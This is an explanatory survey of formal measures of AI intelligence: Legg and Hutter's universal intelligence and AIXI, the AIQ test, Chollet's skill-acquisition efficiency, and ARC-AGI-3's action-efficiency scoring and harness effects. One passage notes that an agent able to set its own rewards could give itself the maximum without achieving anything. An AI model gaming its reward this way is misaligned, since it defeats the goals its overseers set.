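The result about a fixed version of AIXI has the simplest proof. Leike and Hutter define an environment that checks the agent's first action. The reward is 0 forever if that action is the one AIXI would take, and 1 forever otherwise. They choose a machine that gives this environment a weight of 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε among the others. The machine is still universal because it can run every program.

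For the other two results, Leike and Hutter use an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy but gives no further reward after the agent deviates. If AIXI initially assigns a high probability to this environment, it follows the policy unless the policy's expected reward becomes very low. It never finds out whether the punishment is real, because it never deviates. Leike and Hutter call these initial probabilities a dogmatic prior.

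They also prove that Pareto dominance can't rank any agents here, because no agent dominates another over all computable environments. For any agent and rival, they can build an environment that rewards the agent and punishes the rival at the point where their behaviour differs. C beats D on all eight tasks of the running example, but some computable environment would reward D and not C.

### Replies about the reference machine

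*Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that theorists who work with Kolmogorov complexity usually deal with the problem of machine choice by proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. This defence fails for rankings of agents, because the order depends on the machine. If two agents earn different expected rewards in any environment, each does better than the other somewhere, since neither Pareto-dominates the other. A machine that puts nearly all its weight on one of those environments will rank the agents one way, and a machine that puts nearly all its weight on the other will reverse the ranking.

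A more promising reply is that these machines are artificial. Leike and Hutter describe their examples as unnatural, and their theorems don't imply that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change the results so much. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can change how agents rank. They suggested using only simple machines and expected the choice among them to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

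It is hard to define "simple" or "natural" without already having a machine to measure with. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the chosen machine and a standard machine can each run the other's programs with a short interpreter, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. The requirement may also be too weak. Their dogmatic prior uses a biased machine to make AIXI follow a chosen policy whenever the policy's expected reward exceeds a threshold. For a threshold of 0.001, the biased machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The interpreter in the other direction is longer, but its length depends on the policy's complexity, and "do nothing" is a very simple policy. They also report that Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another and found that the calculation has no stable solution.

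Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, propose using only symmetric machines, which assign the same complexity to an environment and to its twin, where rewards and punishments are swapped. Rewards can range from −1 to 1. On a symmetric machine, an agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0, because it loses in each twin what it gains in the original environment. An agent that mistakes punishments for rewards gets the negative of the score it would otherwise get.

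Symmetry gives the scale a sensible zero but leaves most of the choice of universal machine open. Alexander and Hutter show how to convert any universal machine into a symmetric one, so a machine that gives chess environments extra weight would still do so after the conversion. They suggest this may be an advantage, since a tester could measure chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess environments have short programs. That is a reasonable use of the formula, but the tester is then choosing the weights, as in an ordinary test suite.

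### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate an agent's universal intelligence, because no program can compute K for every string. Legg and Hutter reply that they have given a definition of intelligence, not a test for it. They compare it to one standard definition of randomness, under which a sequence is random if it contains no computable pattern. Nobody can check for every pattern, but statisticians can test for many of them.

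One way to get a usable test is to replace K with a measure that also counts a program's running time. Hernández-Orallo's C-test does this for letter series such as "a, d, g, j", where the next letter is m. It uses only series whose simplest explanation is much simpler than any alternative, which makes the answers less dependent on the choice of reference machine. *Artificiality's First Exam* presents a version of the C-test that uses a language model as the reference machine. Legg and Hutter object that the C-test only requires prediction, whereas an agent's actions also affect what happens next.

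Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built an interactive test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Instead of calculating each environment's complexity, they generate random programs and run them as environments. Each additional bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so short programs come up more often and the weighting happens automatically. The agent's score is its average reward over N programs:

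AIQ(π) = (1/N) · Σ V(π, pᵢ)

Here V(π, pᵢ) is the agent's average reward per step in one trial with program pᵢ. This method differs slightly from the original formula because it weights each environment by all the programs that produce it, not just the shortest.

Legg and Veness chose BF, a programming language with eight instructions, as the reference machine. Almost any sequence of BF instructions is a working program, so programs are easy to sample at random. They added an instruction that produces a random symbol so that environments could involve chance. At each step, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation.

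Some programs never finish, and no method can identify all of them in advance. Legg and Veness discarded any program that took more than 1,000 computing steps to respond to an action, which left about 90 per cent. They also discarded programs that read no input or wrote no output. The first bit of each program determines whether the sign of every reward is reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of 0. To reduce noise, they ran each program with both signs and took more samples from the kinds of program where an agent's results varied most.

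They tested six agents. The table lists them from lowest to highest AIQ in trials of 100,000 steps.

| Agent | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks every action with equal probability |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns the long-run value of each action after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions |
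| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and plans by simulating possible futures |

This is the order that Legg and Veness expected. In shorter trials, every learning agent's score fell and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, lost its lead, while the others kept their order. MC-AIXI learns the most powerful model but needs more time to learn it. The ranking therefore depends on the length of the trial as well as on the machine. Giving MC-AIXI more computing time for its simulations consistently raised its score.

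The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols, swapped the positions of the reward and the observation, or raised the computing limit. These checks are encouraging but limited, because every version still used BF. They describe their results as a single data point on whether natural machines behave well, and take some comfort in BF being the first and only machine they tried. They tuned the learning agents' settings on the test itself and reported the best results, which may have raised the scores.

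The sampled environments hardly resemble tasks that people care about. Legg and Veness found that programs of fewer than five symbols produced dull environments, and they could not understand many of the programs with around 30 symbols. A high AIQ shows that an agent can find patterns in the output of short random programs, but it does not show whether the agent could run an office or drive a car.

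*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite set of tasks, each with its own weight and a score between 0 and 1. This is easy to calculate, but someone still has to choose the tasks and weights.

### The objection to Occam's razor

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, agree with Legg and Hutter that intelligence should involve good decisions in many environments, but they reject giving simpler environments more weight. They call "simplicity" vague and say they know of no serious reason to think simple environments are more likely than complex ones. In nature, the two exist side by side, with particles combining into molecules and molecules into living things. Dominitz and Manski point out that machine learning researchers' arguments for preferring simple hypotheses concern the amount of computation needed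 and prediction from limited data, and don't require the truth to be simple.

The formula is less open to the charge of vagueness than the slogan, because K has an exact definition once someone has chosen a machine. There is also a mathematical reason to favor simpler environments to some degree. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, and the total weight has to be finite, so the weights must eventually shrink towards 0 as complexity grows. Because the weights are unequal, Legg and Hutter reject the argument that "no free lunch" theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Those theorems apply when every problem is equally likely, in which case all methods do equally well on average.

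But this reasoning doesn't justify halving the weight with every additional bit, and it doesn't determine the order of the simplest environments, which contribute most of the score. Legg and Hutter's main defence is that using Occam's razor is part of what people mean by intelligence, even when it leads to a bad outcome. That supports rewarding agents for preferring simple explanations, but it doesn't show that an agent with a high score will do well in the actual world.

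Dominitz and Manski note that the formula is a Bayesian criterion, which averages results across environments, weighting each by a subjective probability. Decision theorists also use criteria that need no probabilities. Maximin ranks agents by their worst result. Minimax regret ranks them by their largest shortfall from the best available result in any environment, with smaller shortfalls ranking higher.

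C ranks first on both criteria in the running example, for any reference machine. It has the highest minimum, and its largest shortfall is 0.4, compared with 0.95 for D and 1 for A and B.

But neither criterion works over all computable environments. Maximin fails because some environments give every agent zero reward, the same problem that ruled out worst-task scoring in XLand. Minimax regret fails because, for any agent that doesn't choose at random, some environment gives a reward of 0 for the agent's first action and 1 for any other, so the agent's maximum regret is 1. These criteria can rank agents only if someone first rules out unrealistic environments. Dominitz and Manski would accept this, since they regard the ability to decide which possibilities are realistic as central to intelligence.

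### Goals, computation and prior knowledge

The formula reduces every goal to a reward signal. Legg and Hutter chose this because a tester can't assume that an animal or a machine understands instructions. They acknowledge the drawback that an agent has to discover what the task is as well as how to do it, and a low score doesn't show which of these it failed to do. Each XLand agent, by contrast, is given its goal but never observes its reward. Such an agent would score 0 on a symmetric machine, however many goals it could achieve.

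Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system to observe the environment and issue rewards. If an agent could set its own rewards, it could give itself the maximum without achieving anything, which they compare to a person taking drugs. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, considers reward maximisation as one of six possible definitions of intelligence, but prefers one based on how well an agent predicts the future and benefits from its predictions, partly because he wants to compare people with machines.

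Universal intelligence does not penalize agents for using more computing power. An agent could in principle score well by looking up every action in an enormous table. Leike and Hutter's results show that a table of AIXI's actions for a long enough opening period would score almost as much as AIXI itself, which has the maximum score, because later rewards count for less and less. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence and regard efficiency as an important but separate quality. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

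The measure partly accounts for how quickly an agent learns from experience, because an agent that is slow to find a good strategy misses rewards. But it does not account for what the agent knew at the start, so an agent that already knows how to act in the simplest environments can score as well as one that works it out during the test. Chollet's objection that skill alone is not intelligence therefore applies to this measure.

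Prior knowledge can matter more in practice than general learning ability. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would start with no knowledge of roads. Google's self-driving system would be much safer, although AIXI would do better in environments unrelated to driving. People depend on prior knowledge too. Legg and Hutter suspected that humans might not score especially high on their measure, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Legg and Veness describe a related test, with small environments and random rules, in which people did no better than a simple Q-learning program.

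## Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposes a measure that takes prior knowledge into account, as universal intelligence does not. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and he argues against scoring skill alone in four steps:

1. Developers can raise a machine's skill at a known task by building in knowledge of the task or by training on more data.
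2. Neither method has to improve the machine's ability to deal with situations that it and its developers have never met.
3. Intelligence is that ability, and skill is only its product.
4. A high skill score is therefore not evidence of intelligence unless the tester also knows how much knowledge and training went into it.

Chollet supports the first two steps with a hypothetical program that stores situations together with good responses. For each new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and repeats that response. With unlimited data it could master any video game, but its ability to generalise would never improve. A real example is OpenAI Five, which played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the battle game Dota 2 and beat top human players, but only in a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people well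 below champion level found reliable ways to win.

People infer intelligence from skill because this usually works for other people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and probably could have learned many other things. Deep Blue's skill at chess is evidence only of its programmers' ability to learn.

The third step is the easiest to dispute because it is a definition. Legg and Hutter, for example, accept that an enormous table of good actions could count as intelligent. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one, and he considers skill the right measure when the task itself is the goal. But someone who rejects his definition can still accept that a skill score doesn't show how well an agent will learn its next task.

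Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem if developers know them in advance, as they do with the 57 Atari games. New levels from a known generator are little better, because developers can produce unlimited similar training data. Chollet calls success on such levels local generalisation. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations the developers couldn't foresee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. XLand's test games came from the same generator as its training games, so by this standard they mostly test local generalisation.

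### The formula and its terms

Chollet separates a learner from what it produces. An "intelligent system" trains on a task and produces a "skill program", which then takes the test without learning anything more. The definition also needs these terms:

- The scope is the set of tasks on which a tester compares systems.
- The skill threshold θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task.
- The task value ω is how much the tester cares about reaching that threshold.
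- A curriculum C is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training.

The other three terms measure information. H(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, which Legg and Hutter write as K(x), and H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x given y as input. S is the shortest program that reaches the threshold on the test, and L₀ is the learner before training.

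Priors are the share of S that the learner already has at the start:

P = (H(S) − H(S | L₀)) / H(S)

Experience is the relevant new information that the training data offer at each step, added up over the curriculum:

E = Σ [H(S | Lₜ) − H(S | Lₜ, dataₜ)] / H(S)

Here Lₜ is the learner at step t. Irrelevant data don't count, and neither do repetitions, unless the learner failed to absorb the information the first time.

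Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test goes beyond the training. If R is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, then

GD = H(S | R, L₀) / H(S)

Chollet's text describes generalization difficulty (GD) as the fraction of S that R and L₀ explain, but his formula gives the fraction they leave unexplained. His argument requires the second.

Suppose a program has to label points on a line as true or false, and its training examples are −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The rule "true if above 0" is very short and fits both examples, but it mislabels a test point at −0.1 whose correct label is true. A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one would label that point correctly. The task has some generalisation difficulty because the shortest rule that fits the training data fails on the test point.

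The intelligence of a system over a scope is then

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E)]

The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system to the threshold, and Pr(C) is the probability of each. A system that reaches the threshold in half of its training runs therefore gets about half the credit. The fraction is larger when the test requires more than the training did, and smaller when the system had more relevant information, whether built in or learned. Chollet also gives a version that replaces the fixed threshold with the highest skill the system can reach.

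### Three learners with the same skill

Suppose three systems reach a threshold of 0.9 on one task with a value of 1, and the shortest solution is 100 bits long. The first two, a fast learner and a slow learner, each start with 20 of those bits. The fast learner needs to see the other 80 only once, while the slow learner needs to see them twice and so uses 160 bits of experience. The third system starts with 80 bits and learns the last 20 immediately.

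| Learner | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Well informed | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

The slow learner scores lower than the fast one only because it used more experience. The well-informed learner used the least experience of the three but scores lowest. Its prior knowledge limits GD to 0.2 because it lacked only 20 of the 100 bits at the start. A system that started with the complete solution would score 0.

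A table of finished scores contains none of this information, so the formula can't rank the four invented agents. The formula rates the systems that produced the agents' skill programs, but the scores only measure the programs themselves. C has almost no intelligence on this measure if it is a collection of scripts that someone wrote for the eight tasks, but it may have a great deal if it learned each task from a few attempts. Even D could be the best learner of the four if it practiced for a minute and the others practiced for years.

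The formula can still give a narrow system a high score. Chollet defines a system's own scope as the valued tasks that it can learn to the threshold, so a system that can learn only one task is averaged over that task alone. If the fast learner in the table can't learn anything else, it scores 0.45 over its own scope but 0.056 over a common set of eight tasks. For a fair comparison, Chollet recommends using only tasks that all the systems can learn. Every system is then scored on the same tasks, but none gets credit for learning tasks that the others can't.

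### Measuring the information

Like universal intelligence, the formula is uncomputable. Gurevich (2024) adds in *On a measure of intelligence* that no computable function approximates H to within a fixed distance.

He also objects to Chollet's use of ratios. Changing the programming language in which H measures length can add a constant to every complexity. If GD is 1/100 in one language, and another adds a million bits to both the numerator and denominator, GD becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. Even adding 10 bits would raise GD from 0.01 to 0.1.

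The constant can also change rankings. In the three-learner example, adding 18 bits to every complexity puts the well-informed learner ahead of the slow one. The fast learner stays ahead of the slow one whatever the constant is, because both started with the same knowledge and GD is the same for both. This supports Chollet's advice to compare only systems with similar priors. The student in the dialogue suggests choosing one language with little built-in information, and Gurevich agrees that this could work in principle.

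Gurevich sees the formalism as inspiration for the approach rather than its foundation, and he notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it. Chollet could accept most of this, because he presents the formula as a guide for research and expects testers to use computable approximations.

Prior knowledge is harder to measure in practice. Everything a language model learned in pretraining counts as a prior on a new task, and nobody knows how much of the task's solution its web-sized training text contains. Chollet acknowledges that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical.

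*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) shows how much earlier training can speed up the learning of a new skill. The researchers trained models on chess, web text or a text notation for molecules without the answers for one skill, then supplied those answers and measured how much training the models needed to acquire it. Once a model's general performance had passed a certain level, each further unit of general improvement reduced the training needed about tenfold in chess and web text, and fourfold for molecules. In the board game Othello, models learned a missing rule within about eight training steps even before they had reached that level. A tester who counted only the training on the new skill would therefore mistake the benefits of earlier training for efficient learning.

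### Values and the human scope

People also choose the task values, which Chollet calls subjective. These values affect rankings just as the weights in an ordinary mean do.

Chollet limits the scope to tasks that matter to people. A fit person can run, swim and climb but could not survive on Venus, so human fitness is general only within a narrow range of environments, and he argues that human thinking is limited in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but they are worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. Since no learner is good at every conceivable problem, a tester has to choose a scope, and Chollet thinks human tasks are the only scope that researchers can meaningfully assess at present.

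In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues object that a definition limited to human tasks shouldn't use the word "general". They point out that even the world's best chess player is weak compared with computers. They would still measure the speed of adaptation, but on any important task, including useful ones that people can't do.

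Chollet had already written that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, so part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "general". The rest is about which tasks to include. Chollet's formula allows either choice, because a tester can give high values to tasks beyond human ability. The proposal from Goldfeder and colleagues also requires a subjective choice, since someone has to decide which tasks are important.

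Artificial tasks make it possible to measure difficulty without reference to people. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) builds tasks from combinations of rules and sets their difficulty by how many rules, and which ones, it leaves out of training. The tasks are not realistic, but anyone can calculate their difficulty. The paper places three of its four levels within local generalisation and describes the last as a small step towards broad generalisation.

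### Is efficient learning the same as intelligence?

Chen argues that intelligence isn't skill-acquisition efficiency, because children learn better than adults, so the definition would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Adults' greater knowledge doesn't answer this objection, because Chollet's formula penalises prior knowledge. A child who knows less and learns a task from less experience would score even higher. Chollet could reply that the measure averages over many tasks, and that adults may learn enough of them more efficiently to score higher overall. He could also accept the result, since he doesn't claim to capture everything people mean by intelligence.

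Chen also objects that learning curves can cross. One student may reach 90 per cent of the final skill sooner, while another progresses faster from there. The formula avoids this ambiguity by fixing a threshold, but the ranking can then depend on where the tester sets it. Chen's claim that the definition assumes unlimited data is weaker, because the formula counts all relevant new data against the learner.

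In a reply that Gurevich quotes, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked more broadly what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. A good answer would include evidence that high-scoring systems also learn useful new work quickly. Chollet agrees that an intelligence test needs this kind of evidence, but he had not provided it for his own test.

### Puzzles in place of the formula

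That test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which researchers now call ARC-AGI-1. Its 1,000 puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to pick out the object that appears most often. The score is the share of puzzles solved.

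ARC is designed to hold priors and experience constant instead of calculating any of the formula's information terms, so that the remaining differences in score reflect how well the solvers learn.

| Term | What ARC does | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | Relies only on basic ideas about objects, goals, numbers and geometry | Whatever else a solver knows |
| Experience | Gives a few examples per puzzle | Training before the test |
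| Generalisation difficulty | Uses new puzzles and keeps 200 of them private | How difficult each puzzle is |
| Skill threshold | Requires an exact answer within three tries | Partial success |
| Task value | Counts every puzzle equally | How much any of them matters |

Developers soon used both built-in knowledge and extensive training data to raise scores on ARC. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of operations that its developers had written by hand. Later developers could have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on its successful reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this happened, deliberately or not, with leading models on both ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think,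 the model's reasoning used ARC's number-to-colour mapping, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a very different solver, CompressARC. It starts with a randomly initialised network for each puzzle, trains on that puzzle alone and solves 20 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles. This is about the same share as the 2020 winner solved on the private set, but CompressARC used no earlier training data. Chollet's formula could reflect that difference, unlike the share of puzzles solved.

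The formula has no term for computing power, although Chollet suggests adding one where it matters. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that solvers with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. In one case that Chollet and colleagues verified, extra software around Gemini 3 Pro raised its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle.

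Chollet had already proposed a more direct test in 2019. The solver would request new examples of a puzzle, answer them and receive feedback until it was reliably correct. Its score would depend on how much feedback it needed. Researchers would then measure the solver's experience instead of trying to hold it constant.

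## Action efficiency in ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 turn-based games that measures a player's experience directly. A player's score depends on how many actions it needs to finish the games the first time it encounters them. In Chollet's terms, a player that needs fewer actions has acquired the skill from less experience.

Each game displays a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press some of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning. ARC Prize tells models only that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win, and how to format a reply. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine the rules the player has worked out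 so far.

According to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers tried to keep the games unfamiliar by leaving out letters, numbers and conventional symbols. They also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Random play should finish a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though the designers accept some lucky wins on the tutorial.

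ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and reserves the other 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder for both people and machines, and their rules overlap little with those of the public games, so equal scores on the public and hidden sets are not equivalent.

### From actions to a score

The metric is Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). ARC Prize calculates it in four steps:

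1. On each level, divide the human baseline h by the agent's number of actions a and square the result. The level score is min(1.15, (h/a)²), or 0 if the agent doesn't finish the level.
2. Average the level scores within each game, giving level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on.
3. Limit the game score to the share of the total weight that belongs to completed levels.
4. Take the mean over all games.

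The baseline is the median number of actions taken by first-time players who completed the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason or use software tools between moves without lowering its score.

Suppose a game has three levels, each with a human baseline of 10.

| Level | Agent's actions | (h/a)² | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
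| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1.15 | 3 |

The game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1.15) / 6 = 0.825. If the agent took 5, 10 and 20 actions instead, it would use the same total but score only 0.65, because its slowest level would have the most weight.

The limit in step 3 affects an agent that plays the early levels very efficiently and then gets stuck. If it finished levels 1 and 2 in five actions each but never finished level 3, its weighted average would be 0.575. Because the first two levels carry half the weight, the limit lowers its score to 0.5.

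(The formula in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32. The report's own description gives a maximum of 1.15, as the scoring documentation does.)

ARC Prize squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions to separate near-human play clearly from wasteful play. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the credit instead of half. A cap on each level's score limits the reward for shortcuts. Without it, an agent that found a two-action exploit on a 20-action level would score 100 on that level, where matching the human scores 1. Scoring each level separately also keeps long levels from dominating. In one game, the sixth level takes about ten times as many actions as the first.

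The four invented agents can be scored this way if each of the eight tasks is treated as a one-level game, and an agent's normalised score on a task as the number of human actions divided by the number of agent actions. A score of 0 means the agent never finishes the game.

| Agent | Capped mean | RHAE |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 |

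C finishes all eight games but takes about 1.7 times as many actions as the human, so squaring lowers its score from 0.6 to 0.36, below that of A, which fails five of the eight. D needs 20 times as many actions as the human, and ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline on a level. An agent that is efficient on a few games can therefore get a higher RHAE score than one that is slow but dependable on all of them.

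### What "humans solve 100 per cent" means

ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100 per cent of ARC-AGI-3 means that every game was finished by at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it. ARC Prize revised or dropped games that didn't meet this condition, so the figure results from how it selected games and doesn't measure how many a typical player can finish.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 members of the public who played at a testing centre in San Francisco. Each person could attempt a game only once. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize released records of 342 attempts at the 25 public games. Players finished the game in 145 of those attempts (42 per cent). All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

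OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public set. This is compatible with ARC Prize's claim. In a game called sp80, for example, two of the 12 players finished all six levels, so it counts as solvable by humans. But most of the others stopped at level 4 or earlier, and the early levels have little weight. Even if every player had matched the baseline on every level they completed, the 12 would have averaged no more than 35 per cent. Extra actions lower the score further, and a player who takes 1.5 times the baseline number of actions on a level gets 0.44 for it.

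An agent that scores 48 per cent on the public games has therefore matched the average tester. To score 100 per cent, it must play every game about as efficiently as a typical successful player. Commentators have confused these two standards. Alberto, for example, writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90 per cent, which the game records contradict.

The average may partly reflect how hard people tried. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although players had at least 20 minutes. Players who wanted more $5 bonuses had a reason to abandon a difficult game. ARC Prize excluded the sessions of people who rushed through the games with little effort, but others may have given up on a game they could have finished.

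Until April 2026, ARC Prize used a stricter baseline, the second-best player on each level, and capped level scores at 1. It found that on at least one level, an early choice made before the player could know better ruled out the shortest solution. With the strict baseline, one such choice could dominate a player's score. The cap also kept players who easily beat the baseline on every level but one from reaching 100 per cent. ARC Prize therefore switched to the median successful player and raised the cap to 1.15, which increased scores by about half a percentage point.

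The new cap lets an agent make up for a slow level. In the three-level game above, an agent that took 20, 9 and 9 actions would score exactly 1. ARC Prize still describes a score of 100 per cent as matching or beating the baseline on every level, but that description is no longer strictly true.

### From below 1 per cent to 100

At launch, no leading model reached 1 per cent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports original scores of 0.37 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the leader, and 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.6. In the April revision of the technical report, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26 to 0.20. A more lenient baseline can't lower a score, so ARC Prize must have changed something besides the scoring rules.

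Scores rose very quickly after that. The table combines the April revision with two ARC Prize sources, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the score list in *Results*.

| 2026 | Model | Score, % |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9 |
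| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72 |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09 |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00 |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. ARC Prize lists the November scores without naming the harness. GPT-6's score on that list, 99.95 per cent, matches its Provider Adapter result, so the November scores may not be comparable with Opus 5's 30.16 per cent. Some recent models still do badly. Grok 4.7 scored 10.05 per cent in September, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82 per cent in October.

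### Is the harness part of the agent?

ARC Prize originally described its official test as having no harness, the software written around a model, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than the ingenuity of the harness's author. In early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one public game but left it at 0 on another. ARC Prize also built a Human Intelligence Harness, designed to include as much human knowledge as possible. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, it scores 95.3 per cent on the public set.

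Software always controls what a model remembers between moves. OpenAI examined this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent, and found that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

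OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and reduced its output to about a sixth, by changing two settings. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier thinking available, and compaction replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score and tested only the public games, but both settings are general features it already uses in its own products rather than a strategy written for ARC-AGI-3.

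Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted that distinction. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that any customer can use, provided testers report them and the cost. He acknowledges that using different settings for different companies' models may make comparisons less fair.

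ARC Prize now reports two results. One uses its Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes of its own choosing. The other uses the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize argues that the first shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the second shows how well each model works with the memory features its developer designed for it. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

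For GPT-6 Astra, the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. It scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness at the maximum setting. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7 with 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

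*VISTA* shows how much a harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. It adds features to the harness one at a time and tests GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games after each addition.

| Setup | RHAE, % |
|---|---|
| Official test, with each frame as a grid of numbers | 13.33 |
| Frames shown as images | 47.32 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.82 |
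| Notes, with advice to build a model of the game | 70.05 |
| Stored frames that the model can re-examine | 94.10 |
| Exact pixel values on request | 99.00 |

Showing the model images instead of number grids accounts for the largest gain, 34 points. This counts against ARC Prize's early conclusion that perception and the format of the test weren't holding models back. But in the finished harness, the model did about as well with number grids as with images. The format mattered most when the model had few other aids, so no feature should be assigned a fixed number of points.

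The third row also gives reason to doubt ARC Prize's view that the official action budget has a negligible effect. ARC Prize reasons that a level that takes more than five times the baseline is worth less than 4 per cent of full credit. But an agent has to finish each level to reach the next, so stopping it early also removes any credit it might have earned on later levels. In *VISTA*, relaxing both limits raised the score by more than 4 points.

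### What the action count leaves out

Banwait (2026) notes in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that RHAE does not count internal computation, which favours agents that analyse and plan extensively before they move. An agent with access to code can also rehearse its moves in a simulation. In one harness that allowed this, Astra wrote a maze solver, a combat solver and a patrol model for a single game. Participants in the human study had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

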